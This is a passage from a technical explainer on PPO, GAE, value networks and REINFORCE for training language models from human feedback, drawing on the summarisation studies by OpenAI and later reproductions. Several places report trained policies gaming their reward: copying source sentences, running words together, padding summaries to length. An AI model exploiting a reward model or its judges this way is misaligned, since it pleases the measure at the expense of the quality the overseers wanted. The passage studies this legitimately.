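| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.471 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, for instance, the second token's advantage is $-0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.18$. This token lowered the prediction, but its advantage is now positive because the response ended well.

At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel. Each one enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first survives:

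$$\hat{A}_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T) - V(s_t)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate is the reward actually received minus a baseline, which is the value network's prediction. The baseline depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written, so by the earlier proof it leaves the average gradient unchanged, however bad the prediction is. This estimate involves no bootstrapping, which is the use of later predictions in place of rewards.

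Suppose the network wrongly predicts 0.3 instead of 0.8 before the second token. At $\lambda = 0$ the first token's advantage falls from 0.3 to −0.2, so the update makes a good token less probable. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it falls only from 0.471 to 0.446, and at $\lambda = 1$ it stays at 0.5. The second token's advantage at $\lambda = 1$ rises from 0.2 to 0.7. But any other token at that position would have gained the same 0.5, so the error cancels on average and adds only noise.

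### What an accurate network offers

One reason to use a value network is to reduce noise in estimates of each action's effect. Schulman and colleagues observe that the total reward mixes an action's effect with those of all the actions before and after it, so the noise grows with the length of the episode. In a 1,000-token response, for example, the final score depends on 999 tokens besides the one being evaluated.

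Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95 can cut the variance of the first token's advantage about a hundredfold in a 1,000-token response. Suppose the value network's predictions are exactly right and the one-step errors all have the same variance $v$. The errors are then uncorrelated, and those after position $t$ are pure noise in token $t$'s advantage. At $\lambda = 1$ the first token's advantage has variance $1000v$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it has variance $v/(1-0.95^2)$, or about $10v$. In a 48-token response, the same change cuts the variance to about a fifth of its value at $\lambda = 1$. With perfect predictions, this reduction adds no bias. Averaging over more responses also reduces variance, but a hundredfold reduction would take a hundred times as many responses.

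The value network's other benefit is that it can assign credit to particular tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues illustrate correct credit with a model's eight-step solution to a school problem about the vertex of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square raise the chance of a correct final answer by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six leave it unchanged. In another solution, a misreading of the question lowers the chance by 0.6. A method that gives every token the same advantage would need many responses to separate the decisive steps from the rest.

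A value network also provides a baseline when the policy generates only one response per prompt. As Wei and colleagues note, GRPO needs at least two, because it compares responses with one another.

All of these benefits except the last depend on accurately predicting what each token changes. Inaccurate predictions can introduce bias, which Schulman and colleagues warn is more harmful than variance because more data does not remove it.

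### How the final reward fades

When the only reward comes at the end, the GAE sum can be rearranged to show where each advantage comes from:

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, r_T + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms form a weighted average of the actual reward and the network's later predictions. Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ for summaries of up to 48 tokens. For the first of 48 tokens, the actual reward has a weight of $0.95^{47}$, or about 0.09, and the predictions have the other 0.91. For the first of 1,000 tokens, the reward's weight is about $6 \times 10^{-23}$.

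An early token can still receive the right advantage if the network has learned to predict the reward. But the same decay can also affect how the network learns. Many implementations compute the target for the squared error from the same GAE sum, $G_t = \hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, as *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for an early token then consists almost entirely of the network's own predictions for later tokens, on average about 20 tokens ahead. Information about the reward therefore takes many updates to spread from the end of the response to the early tokens, and the correct values keep changing during that time because the policy does.

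Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the setting $\lambda = 0.95$ to robotics and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. Because a language model usually receives one score at the end, they argue that the value network should learn with $\lambda = 1$, so that every token's target is the reward actually received. They also argue that squared-error training tolerates the extra noise better than the policy gradient does, and that the policy can keep a lower $\lambda$. The two settings can differ because the GAE formula works with predictions from a network trained in any way.

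### Starting from a reward model

Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. A program gave each response a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and there was no KL penalty. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The program ignored length, so the cause had to lie in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position and found a positive bias that was larger for earlier tokens.

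They attributed this to the common practice of starting the value network as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished text, and it tends to give unfinished text low scores. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, gives an example. Its reward model's outputs for the last five tokens of a summary, "leave me alone?" and the end-of-text token, are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and only the last of these is a valid score.

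A value network that starts as a copy of this reward model initially predicts the same numbers. The prediction rises at each of these tokens, so every one-step error is positive, and GAE adds them up. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no KL penalty, the advantages of "me", "alone", the question mark and the end-of-text token are 4.91, 4.44, 2.46 and 0.41. This pattern comes from the tokens' positions and has little to do with their quality.

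Yuan and colleagues conclude that such advantages push the policy towards short responses. The GAE formula suggests why. If the policy stops, the estimate uses the actual reward, but if it continues, most of the estimate comes from value predictions for the next few dozen tokens. These predictions are too low, so the estimates unduly favour stopping. At $\lambda = 1$, the same predictions would have added noise but no bias.

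To address the bad start, they use value pretraining: they freeze the policy, let it write responses, and train only the value network on the actual rewards until its loss is low. The loss drops quickly at first, which they interpret as the network adjusting to the range of the rewards, and then more slowly as it learns which tokens help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy solved 20.6% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when the value network had been pretrained for 50 steps, and 30.1% when it had been pretrained for 100. With 150 steps of pretraining, the policy solved only 25.1%, perhaps because the value network had begun to overfit.

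The table gives the AIME accuracy of the main variants with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, value network started from a reward model | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4% |
| PPO with value pretraining and separate $\lambda$ | 41.9% |
| GRPO, no value network | 35.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but this rise compares a run limited to 8,000 tokens with one limited to 16,000. At the 16,000-token limit, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

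The evidence for value pretraining is stronger than the evidence for separate settings of $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the value network's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The result at 1 matches the "value pretraining only" row on three of the four scores reported for both, so the two rows may describe the same run, with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. In that case, the comparison measures the harm of a noisy policy gradient, and the harm of training the value network at 0.95 remains untested. Wei and colleagues nevertheless used separate settings in 2026, with $\lambda = 1$ for the value network and a policy $\lambda$ that varies with response length.

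Developers who trained on human preferences had mostly found the reward model a harmless or even good starting point for the value network. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the starting point affected numerical stability early on but made no significant difference to whether PPO converged. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), starting from the reward model gave larger losses in the first few iterations than starting from the supervised model, but after about 20 iterations it gave consistently lower losses and a higher reward for the policy.

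Some of these developers already used a short form of value pretraining. The InternLM2 team trained the value network alone for 50 iterations, and *Baichuan 2* (2023) reports doing the same for 20 steps. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a training library, lists temporarily freezing the policy among its standard techniques.

Response length probably explains much of the difference, because the errors Yuan and colleagues describe add up along the response and a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens. Their runs also had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point while the value network recovered. These papers don't test either explanation directly.

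### Checking the predictions against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how accurate a trained value network becomes. A language model can resume from any partial response, so they could estimate the true value directly. They split each solution into reasoning steps, had the policy write 256 continuations from the end of each step, and used the share that reached the correct answer as the estimate. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.03.

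Kazemnejad and colleagues applied this test to two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on grade-school and competition mathematics. For the larger model on competition problems, they counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail, and low values to ones that were almost certain to succeed. Its errors also grew in the later steps of a solution. They suspect that the network memorises the early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later ones.

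In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the value network gave its highest prediction to the best of five possible next steps, all written by the policy from the same partial solution. For most of training, it did little better than a random choice, which would succeed one time in five.

Explained variance, the usual diagnostic, did not reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which practitioners take as a sign of a healthy network. But a network can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose half of all partial solutions have a true value of 0.1 and half 0.9, and every prediction is off by 0.2. The explained variance is then $1 - 0.04/0.16 = 0.75$. Most single steps change the true value by much less than 0.2, so errors of this size can hide the differences that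 token-level credit depends on.

The paper's own method, VinePPO, replaces the value network with sampling during training. At each step of a response, the policy writes nine extra continuations, and their average reward serves as the value. The difference between consecutive values becomes the advantage of every token in the step. These estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, but that measure somewhat favours sampling. An average of nine results, each 0 or 1, cannot come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, so the correct estimates must come mostly from steps where success or failure was nearly certain. The sampled estimates were also far better than the network's on the ranking test, which is more convincing evidence.

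VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO on both datasets and also beat RLOO and GRPO, which give all the tokens of a response the same advantage. The extra continuations made each training step slower (583 seconds against 312 for the 7-billion-parameter model), but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and about 1.5 times less total time. Assigning credit to particular steps within a response did improve training, but the value network was a poor way to do it.

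Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 for PPO and found that 1 worked best, as Ahmadian and colleagues had with preference rewards. Their PPO runs therefore used the value network only as a baseline, so its errors could add noise but no bootstrap bias. VinePPO used differences between neighbouring values, as GAE does at $\lambda = 0$. This complicates the comparison, because PPO and VinePPO differ in how they combine values into advantages as well as in how accurate the values are. The network's poor ranking may explain why lower settings of $\lambda$ did not help PPO, since they rely on the differences that the network got wrong.

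Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for the policy's $\lambda$, where 0.95 and 0.99 worked much better than 1. Their responses could be about eight times as long, which makes the actual reward a noisier signal for each token, and they had pretrained their value network. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so it is unclear whether a carefully trained network ranks steps better than the one in *VinePPO*.

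Both papers used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, rather than human preferences. One wrong step can invalidate a proof or calculation, while a clumsy phrase in a summary may lower its score only slightly. The values of partial summaries may therefore be easier to predict, or may differ so little from token to token that assigning credit precisely matters less. Huang and colleagues report that in summarisation the trained value network comes to act as a reward model for each token, but they show this for only one summary and do not compare the network's predictions with sampled continuations.

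### The cost in memory

Whatever its accuracy, the value network takes up memory. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the standard accounting for the Adam optimiser with numbers of mixed precision, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. Each trained parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps, a total of 16. A frozen parameter needs only the first 2. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs:

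| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value network, trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model, frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |
| Total without the value network | | 140 GB |

These totals exclude any extra copy of the policy used for generating responses, as well as activations, which are the intermediate results that training stores for each token. The models alone would need at least four 80 GB processors with the value network and at least two without it. The value network also makes each iteration take longer, because it has to process every response once to make its predictions and again for its update.

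Moving the frozen reference and reward models to the computer's main memory saves little GPU memory. Huang and colleagues did this when they trained their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, but at this size the two models account for only 28 of the 252 GB. Training needs neither model when a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, as in the setup of Yuan and colleagues. That leaves only the policy and the value network, so removing the value network halves the total from 224 GB to 112 GB.

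## How PPO was used to train summarisers on human feedback

PPO's usual form for language models comes from a 2020 study of summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. It uses a separate value network that starts as a copy of the reward model. The team trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and human judges preferred the results to the summaries the posters had written themselves. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used most of the same procedure for InstructGPT.

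The 2020 study was OpenAI's second attempt at the task, and it changed the collection of human labels more than it changed the algorithm.

### The first attempt produced copiers

Ziegler and colleagues had used PPO for summarisation a year earlier, with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' writers, from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and news articles with summaries, from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. For each dataset they gathered up to 60,000 labels, in which a person picked the best of four summaries of a text.

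On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the trained policy's summary to the post writer's own summary 96% of the time. But they also preferred the post's first three sentences to the writer's summary 97% of the time, and to the policy's summary 55% of the time. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models skipped greetings and other preamble before copying.

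Copying helped keep summaries accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model for false statements, 26 of the copying policy's summaries were accurate, against 8 from the supervised model, which paraphrased badly and swapped names. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers also suspected that labellers favoured copied sentences because they could quickly check whether a sentence came from the source. Labellers who relied on this check would have rejected even good human summaries.

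Two people picking at random from four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time (the appendix's figure; the main text gives 46%). These figures also indicate that the reward model had learned a standard the researchers did not share.

Labelling went on while PPO ran, which made this hard to notice. The program retrained the reward model 19 times so that its training data always included the kind of summary the policy was currently writing. This seemed to help with summaries. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 64% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. However, by the time anyone spotted a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded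 that data quality was probably what limited their results, and they planned to collect labels in batches next time.

### Batches of labels and closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues took posts from the TL;DR collection and kept those whose writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length on comparisons between summaries. After this and other filters, 123,169 posts remained, and they held out about 5% of these for validation.

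The researchers then collected 64,832 comparisons in batches, each comparison between two summaries of the same post. For each batch, they drew summaries from the current policy, the supervised model, the original writers and other sources, and sent pairs to labellers. They trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far and ran PPO against it. The reward model stayed fixed during each run, so the researchers could inspect the labels and the reward model before using them to train a policy. Later batches included the current policy's summaries, so each new reward model could adapt to changes in the policy.

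They also supervised the labellers much more closely. OpenAI paid about 80 contractors by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged, according to its own account of the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The researchers trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls and tracked how often the labellers' choices matched those of the researchers.

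On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was also 73%. Each comparison was between two summaries, so chance agreement is 50%, and 73% is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On the same scale, the 2019 figures were 17% between labellers and researchers and 48% between researchers. The two studies compared different summaries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that by 2020 the labellers were applying the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did.

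### The PPO settings

The two studies used PPO in similar ways. The table gives their settings for Reddit posts.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 0.77 billion | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Policy starts from | Pretrained model | Supervised model |
| Labels | Up to 60,000, best of four | 64,832, better of two |
| Label collection | During PPO training | In batches |
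| Value network | Shares parameters with the policy | Separate, starts from the reward model |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million |

An episode is one summary of one post. Stiennon and colleagues drew the posts for reinforcement learning from a larger set of 287,790, which needed no human labels. Training ran for a million episodes, so the policy summarised each post three or four times. There were about 15 times as many episodes as human comparisons.

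Both studies set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, and Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ for the advantages.

With $\beta = 0.05$, a summary loses one point of reward when it is $e^{20}$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Because probabilities multiply across tokens, a 48-token summary reaches this ratio when the probability of each token rises by an average of only about 52%. The loss is substantial, since one point of reward raises the predicted chance of a labeller preferring the summary from 50% to 73%.

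The starting point also differed, which may have affected copying. Ziegler and colleagues had tried starting PPO from a supervised model. On Reddit posts, that policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time, but just 11 of 30 summaries were accurate, and their labellers preferred the copying policy 80% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also started from a supervised model, but used larger models and better labels, and their policies wrote summaries in their own words. Because these things all changed together, it is unclear from the two studies which mattered most.

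### Why the value network got its own parameters

In the 2019 design, one network served as both policy and value network, with one output for the next token and another for the predicted reward. This saves memory, but both losses then change the same parameters, and early in training, large errors in the value predictions can damage the network's language ability. Stiennon and colleagues therefore used separate networks, which also let them initialise the value network from the reward model, since it was the same size as the policy in all their experiments.

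"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared a PPO run in which the policy and value function shared a network with one in which they had separate networks. The run with separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. This result has since been used to justify training a value network as large as the policy, but the test measured only the reward model's score. No labeller compared the summaries from the two runs, and another experiment in the same study found that past a certain point, policies with higher scores write worse summaries.

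Both runs used some form of value network, so the test supports separating it from the policy when one is used, but doesn't show whether PPO would do worse without one.

Both studies used separate networks for the reward model and the policy. Ziegler and colleagues had tried a shared network, hoping this would make the reward model harder for the policy to exploit, but gave up because the reward model overfitted. They had more than thirty times as many episodes for the policy as labels for the reward model, so they had to repeat the labels many times to keep the shared network good at both tasks.

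### What the labellers preferred

In the main test, labellers compared a model's summary of a validation-set post with the summary by the post's own writer and chose the better one. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-trained policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO-trained policy was about 70%.

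In a second test, labellers rated single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the post's important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the supervised models on all four, most clearly on coverage. It scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the original posters' own summaries.

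The policies' summaries cover more partly because they are longer. OpenAI reports that the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. Adjusting for length reduces the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the original writers' from 70% to about 65%, so length explains between a quarter and a third of the policy's lead. This adjustment makes sense if readers want a single line, but not if they want as many facts as possible in 48 tokens.

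Stiennon and colleagues also tested their policies on news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, without further training on news. These articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a different style. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy scored almost as well as a model of the same size given supervised fine-tuning on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long. At equal length, labellers rated the policy's summaries above the human-written ones in the dataset.

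This transfer is good evidence that the policy had learned something about summaries in general, since a policy that had only learned to imitate Reddit summaries would have done badly on news. The comparison with human writing is less impressive, because the human summaries in both collections are far from the best that people can write. In the 2019 study, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the collection's human-written summary 89% of the time, though those labellers tended to favour copied text. OpenAI says its models have probably not reached human level.

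### How much of the gain came from PPO

The headline comparison, 61% against 43%, is between two models that differ in their data as well as their training algorithm. The supervised model learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The PPO-trained policy was also trained using 64,832 judgments from paid and trained labellers, which took thousands of hours to collect. In a fairer test, labellers would have spent the same hours writing good summaries for supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford this.

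Another difficulty is that the labellers who chose between the final summaries came from the pool that had supplied the training comparisons, so the policy, unlike the supervised model, had learned to please this group in particular. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that training has fitted the labellers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture quality. Their own copying models are an example. Labellers and researchers agreed closely in the 2020 study, which makes the problem much less serious there but does not remove it.

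PPO is only one way to use human comparisons. The simplest alternative, best-of-$N$, leaves the supervised model unchanged. It generates $N$ summaries of a post, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues found that when PPO and best-of-$N$ reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model, as measured by the KL divergence.

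This comparison is the study's most direct evidence about PPO, and it suggests that the summaries' quality came mostly from the reward model. PPO's practical advantage over best-of-$N$ is that its extra computation happens once, during training. The trained policy then writes one summary per post, while best-of-64 has to write and score 64.

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO was compute-intensive, taking about 320 GPU-days, or roughly 28 seconds of GPU time for each of the million short summaries. OpenAI argues that the procedure still takes less compute than scaling up, because the small policy trained on feedback beat a much larger supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues did not run REINFORCE or any other policy gradient method for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the 320 GPU-days a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm would have needed.

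The study strongly supports training on human preferences through a reward model, and shows that PPO is good enough for the purpose. It doesn't show whether PPO's value network, clipping or repeated passes over each batch contributed anything. The NeurIPS meta-review of the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), found little technical novelty but praised the experimental results and the new dataset.

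### An open reproduction

OpenAI released its comparisons, some code and a trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy, but other researchers had trouble reproducing its results. In 2024, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept most of the 2020 settings and trained every model with four random seeds. They used one learning rate for all three stages and all model sizes, whereas the original study had searched for a good value at each stage. They trained their reward models on the 92,858 comparisons in the released training set.

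"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" lists 25 implementation details, many of them inferred from old code. Several concern the end of a summary, because the reward model's score is valid only at the end-of-text token. The program therefore always generates 53 tokens (equivalent to the original 48 under Pythia's tokeniser), cuts the text at the first end-of-text token, and scores what is left. If there is no such token, the summary gets a fixed reward of −1.

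A fixed score of −1 for unfinished summaries makes sense here only because human-written summaries average zero on the reward model's scale. Even then, the penalty is mild. In one of their examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives −3.4 to a complete summary by a supervised model, so a policy writing at that level would score higher by not finishing. The rule starts to encourage the policy to finish once its finished summaries score above −1.

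A related mistake can occur before PPO begins. Programs fill short texts to a common length with padding tokens and ignore these tokens during training. Many developers reuse the end-of-text token as padding to avoid defining a new one. The program then also ignores the real end-of-text token after each summary, so the supervised model never learns to stop.

Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units on each pass to reduce overfitting. The probability the program stores for a token then differs from the one it recomputes, even though the parameters haven't changed. As a result, the probability ratio is no longer 1 at the first update, so PPO may clip tokens because of random noise, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off in all three stages, as Ziegler and colleagues had done for the reward model and the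 policy.

For most of these details, the paper gives a reason without a test. The exception among the PPO details is reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each minibatch to have a standard deviation of 1 and leaves their mean unchanged:

$$r' = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the minibatch's rewards. Policies trained with whitening had a lower win rate, but they also wrote shorter summaries. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the difference almost disappeared, so the lower win rate was mostly due to whitening's effect on length.

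Results improved with model size. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, as the judge instead of people. The accuracy column below shows how often the reward model picked the summary that human labellers preferred, and the next column shows how often it agreed with GPT-3.5.

| Model size | Accuracy on human comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% |
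| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The accuracies are low partly because the validation set is hard, with summaries from 241 pairings of sources, against 47 in the training set. People also agree on such comparisons only about 73% of the time, so 68.9% is closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks. Each doubling of model size added about 2.2 percentage points on average, close to the 1.8 points that Stiennon and colleagues found for their reward models.

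After PPO, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of nearly 80% against the writers' own summaries, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies both outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI released. PPO worked at these sizes with a single untuned learning rate, which is evidence against its reputation for being fragile.

The smallest policies were less reliable. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence from the supervised model rose to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries less than 20% of the time. These policies had begun to run words together without spaces, which presumably let them fit more content into 53 tokens. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty reduced the reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet both runs ended with a higher total reward than the others. PPO had maximised its objective, and the reward model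 was at fault. It agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, even though it matched human choices 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues explain this discrepancy only by saying that the reward model had learned different preferences.

Length is a confounder in the reproduction too, because the PPO-trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models. Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries by the ratio of their length to that of the writer's own summary. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy had a higher win rate than the supervised model in every group, so length alone does not explain its advantage. Its win rate also rose with length, but because GPT-3.5 was the only judge, they could not tell whether the longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased towards length.

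## The case for REINFORCE: treating a response as a single action

Neither the 2020 summarisation study nor its reproduction tested whether PPO needs a value network. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the network's task, predicting reward from partial responses, is unnecessary when training a language model on preferences. They base this on how the reward arrives, how text is generated, and how good the policy already is when reinforcement learning starts.

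The reward model scores only complete responses, and Ahmadian and colleagues do not count the token-level KL penalties as meaningful rewards for partial text. The human comparisons used to train the reward model are also between complete responses. Zeng and colleagues derive the reward model from older statistical models of choice, such as models of how people choose a means of transport. In their derivation, the prompt is the situation and the complete response is the option chosen.

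State transitions are also deterministic, because the new state is always the old text plus the token the policy just added. In contrast, a robot that takes the same step twice may slip the second time, and a value network can help separate a bad step from bad luck. In text generation, all the randomness between the prompt and the finished response comes from the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the problem reduces to a bandit with two states, the prompt and the finished response.

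These two points show that treating a response as one action is legitimate, but not that it is efficient. The policy's later tokens are random, so the reward is still uncertain halfway through a response, and an accurate value network could reduce the noise. The case for efficiency therefore depends mostly on the third point, that the policy is already good. The argument also covers only single responses. A longer exchange includes text that the policy doesn't determine, such as a user's reply or the output of a program.

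### The estimator for a whole response

The method is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks whose units choose their outputs at random and all receive the same reward. Each parameter $w$ changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log g}{\partial w}$$

where $g$ is the probability of the output that the unit chose. The name REINFORCE abbreviates the three factors: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate $\alpha$, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability. Lambert suspects that the name came first and the expansion later.

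Williams proved that the average update never points away from the gradient of the expected reward, and equals it up to a constant if every parameter has the same learning rate. He also gave an episodic version, in which a network runs for several steps and receives one reward at the end. It adds up the eligibilities over the steps and multiplies the sum by $r - b$. For a language model, this is the estimator that Ahmadian and colleagues use:

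$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The two forms are equal because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The factor $R - b$ doesn't depend on $t$, so every token gets the same advantage. If a 40-token summary scores 2 points above the baseline, the update raises the log-probability of all 40 tokens, including the commas and any clumsy phrase, with a weight of 2. A program can therefore compute the gradient as though each token were an action and still implement the response-level algorithm.

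The loss must sum over the tokens of each response. Some programs average over them instead, which divides the response's gradient by its length. If a 50-token response and a 100-token response both have an advantage of −2, each token in the shorter one then gets twice the weight, so training discourages long bad responses less strongly than short ones.

Williams reported that the episodic version of REINFORCE was especially slow, and explained that it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". He also warned that a correct average direction does not guarantee a good result. In one simple case with two actions, the average update always moves towards the better action, but the algorithm can still settle permanently on the worse one.

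### Counting the KL penalty token by token

The KL penalty is the one part of the reward that a program can locate within a response. The response-level estimator adds up the penalties of all tokens and subtracts the total from the score, so a late token shares the penalty for an early one that it could not have affected. Williams noted that when rewards arrive at every step and depend only on earlier events, there is a potentially better way to assign credit. Each token's gradient can use only the rewards from that token onwards:

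$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{s=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})} - b\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the earlier example of a three-token response with a score of 2, the token rewards were −0.05, 0.02 and 1.97. The response-level estimator gives every token the sum of these rewards, 1.94. Summing only the rewards from each token onwards gives 1.94, 1.99 and 1.97.

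Both estimators have the same average because the penalties before position $t$ are fixed by the time the policy chooses token $t$, so dropping them is like changing a baseline. Dropping them only removes noise, and removes little when the penalties are small compared with the score, but tokens no longer share exactly the same advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues reserve the name REINFORCE for the response-level version and use "vanilla policy gradient" for a token-level version with a learned baseline.

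### Why the starting policy matters

Reports from 2016 to 2022 described REINFORCE as too noisy for text, which Ahmadian and colleagues attribute to weak starting models. An untrained policy with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens writes gibberish, so almost every sample gets the same low score, and the few differences between scores give the policy little information about how to write better.

The size of the gradient also depends on how certain the policy is. Take the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits, the numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities $p_v$. Its average squared length is

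$$1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

This quantity is almost exactly 1 for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, but only 0.02 for a policy that gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. A fluent model assigns a probability close to 1 to many of its tokens, such as the second half of a word. These tokens add little noise to the gradient, even though every token in the response has the same advantage.

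The same concentration limits what REINFORCE can learn, since it can only reinforce responses that it samples. If the policy gives a much better kind of response a probability of one in a million, it will probably never sample one during training. The starting policy therefore has to be competent and varied enough to produce responses better than its average.

Translation researchers had met both sides of this before large language models. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a French-to-English translation model from scores alone. For each sentence, the model sampled one translation, received one number for its quality, and updated its parameters with the whole-response estimator. They hoped that ordinary users could supply such scores, because correcting a translation or writing a new one takes professional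 skill. They describe a related method for linear models as reinforcement learning with a single state, which is the bandit view that Ahmadian and colleagues later applied to language models. (Julia Kreutzer is an author of both papers.)

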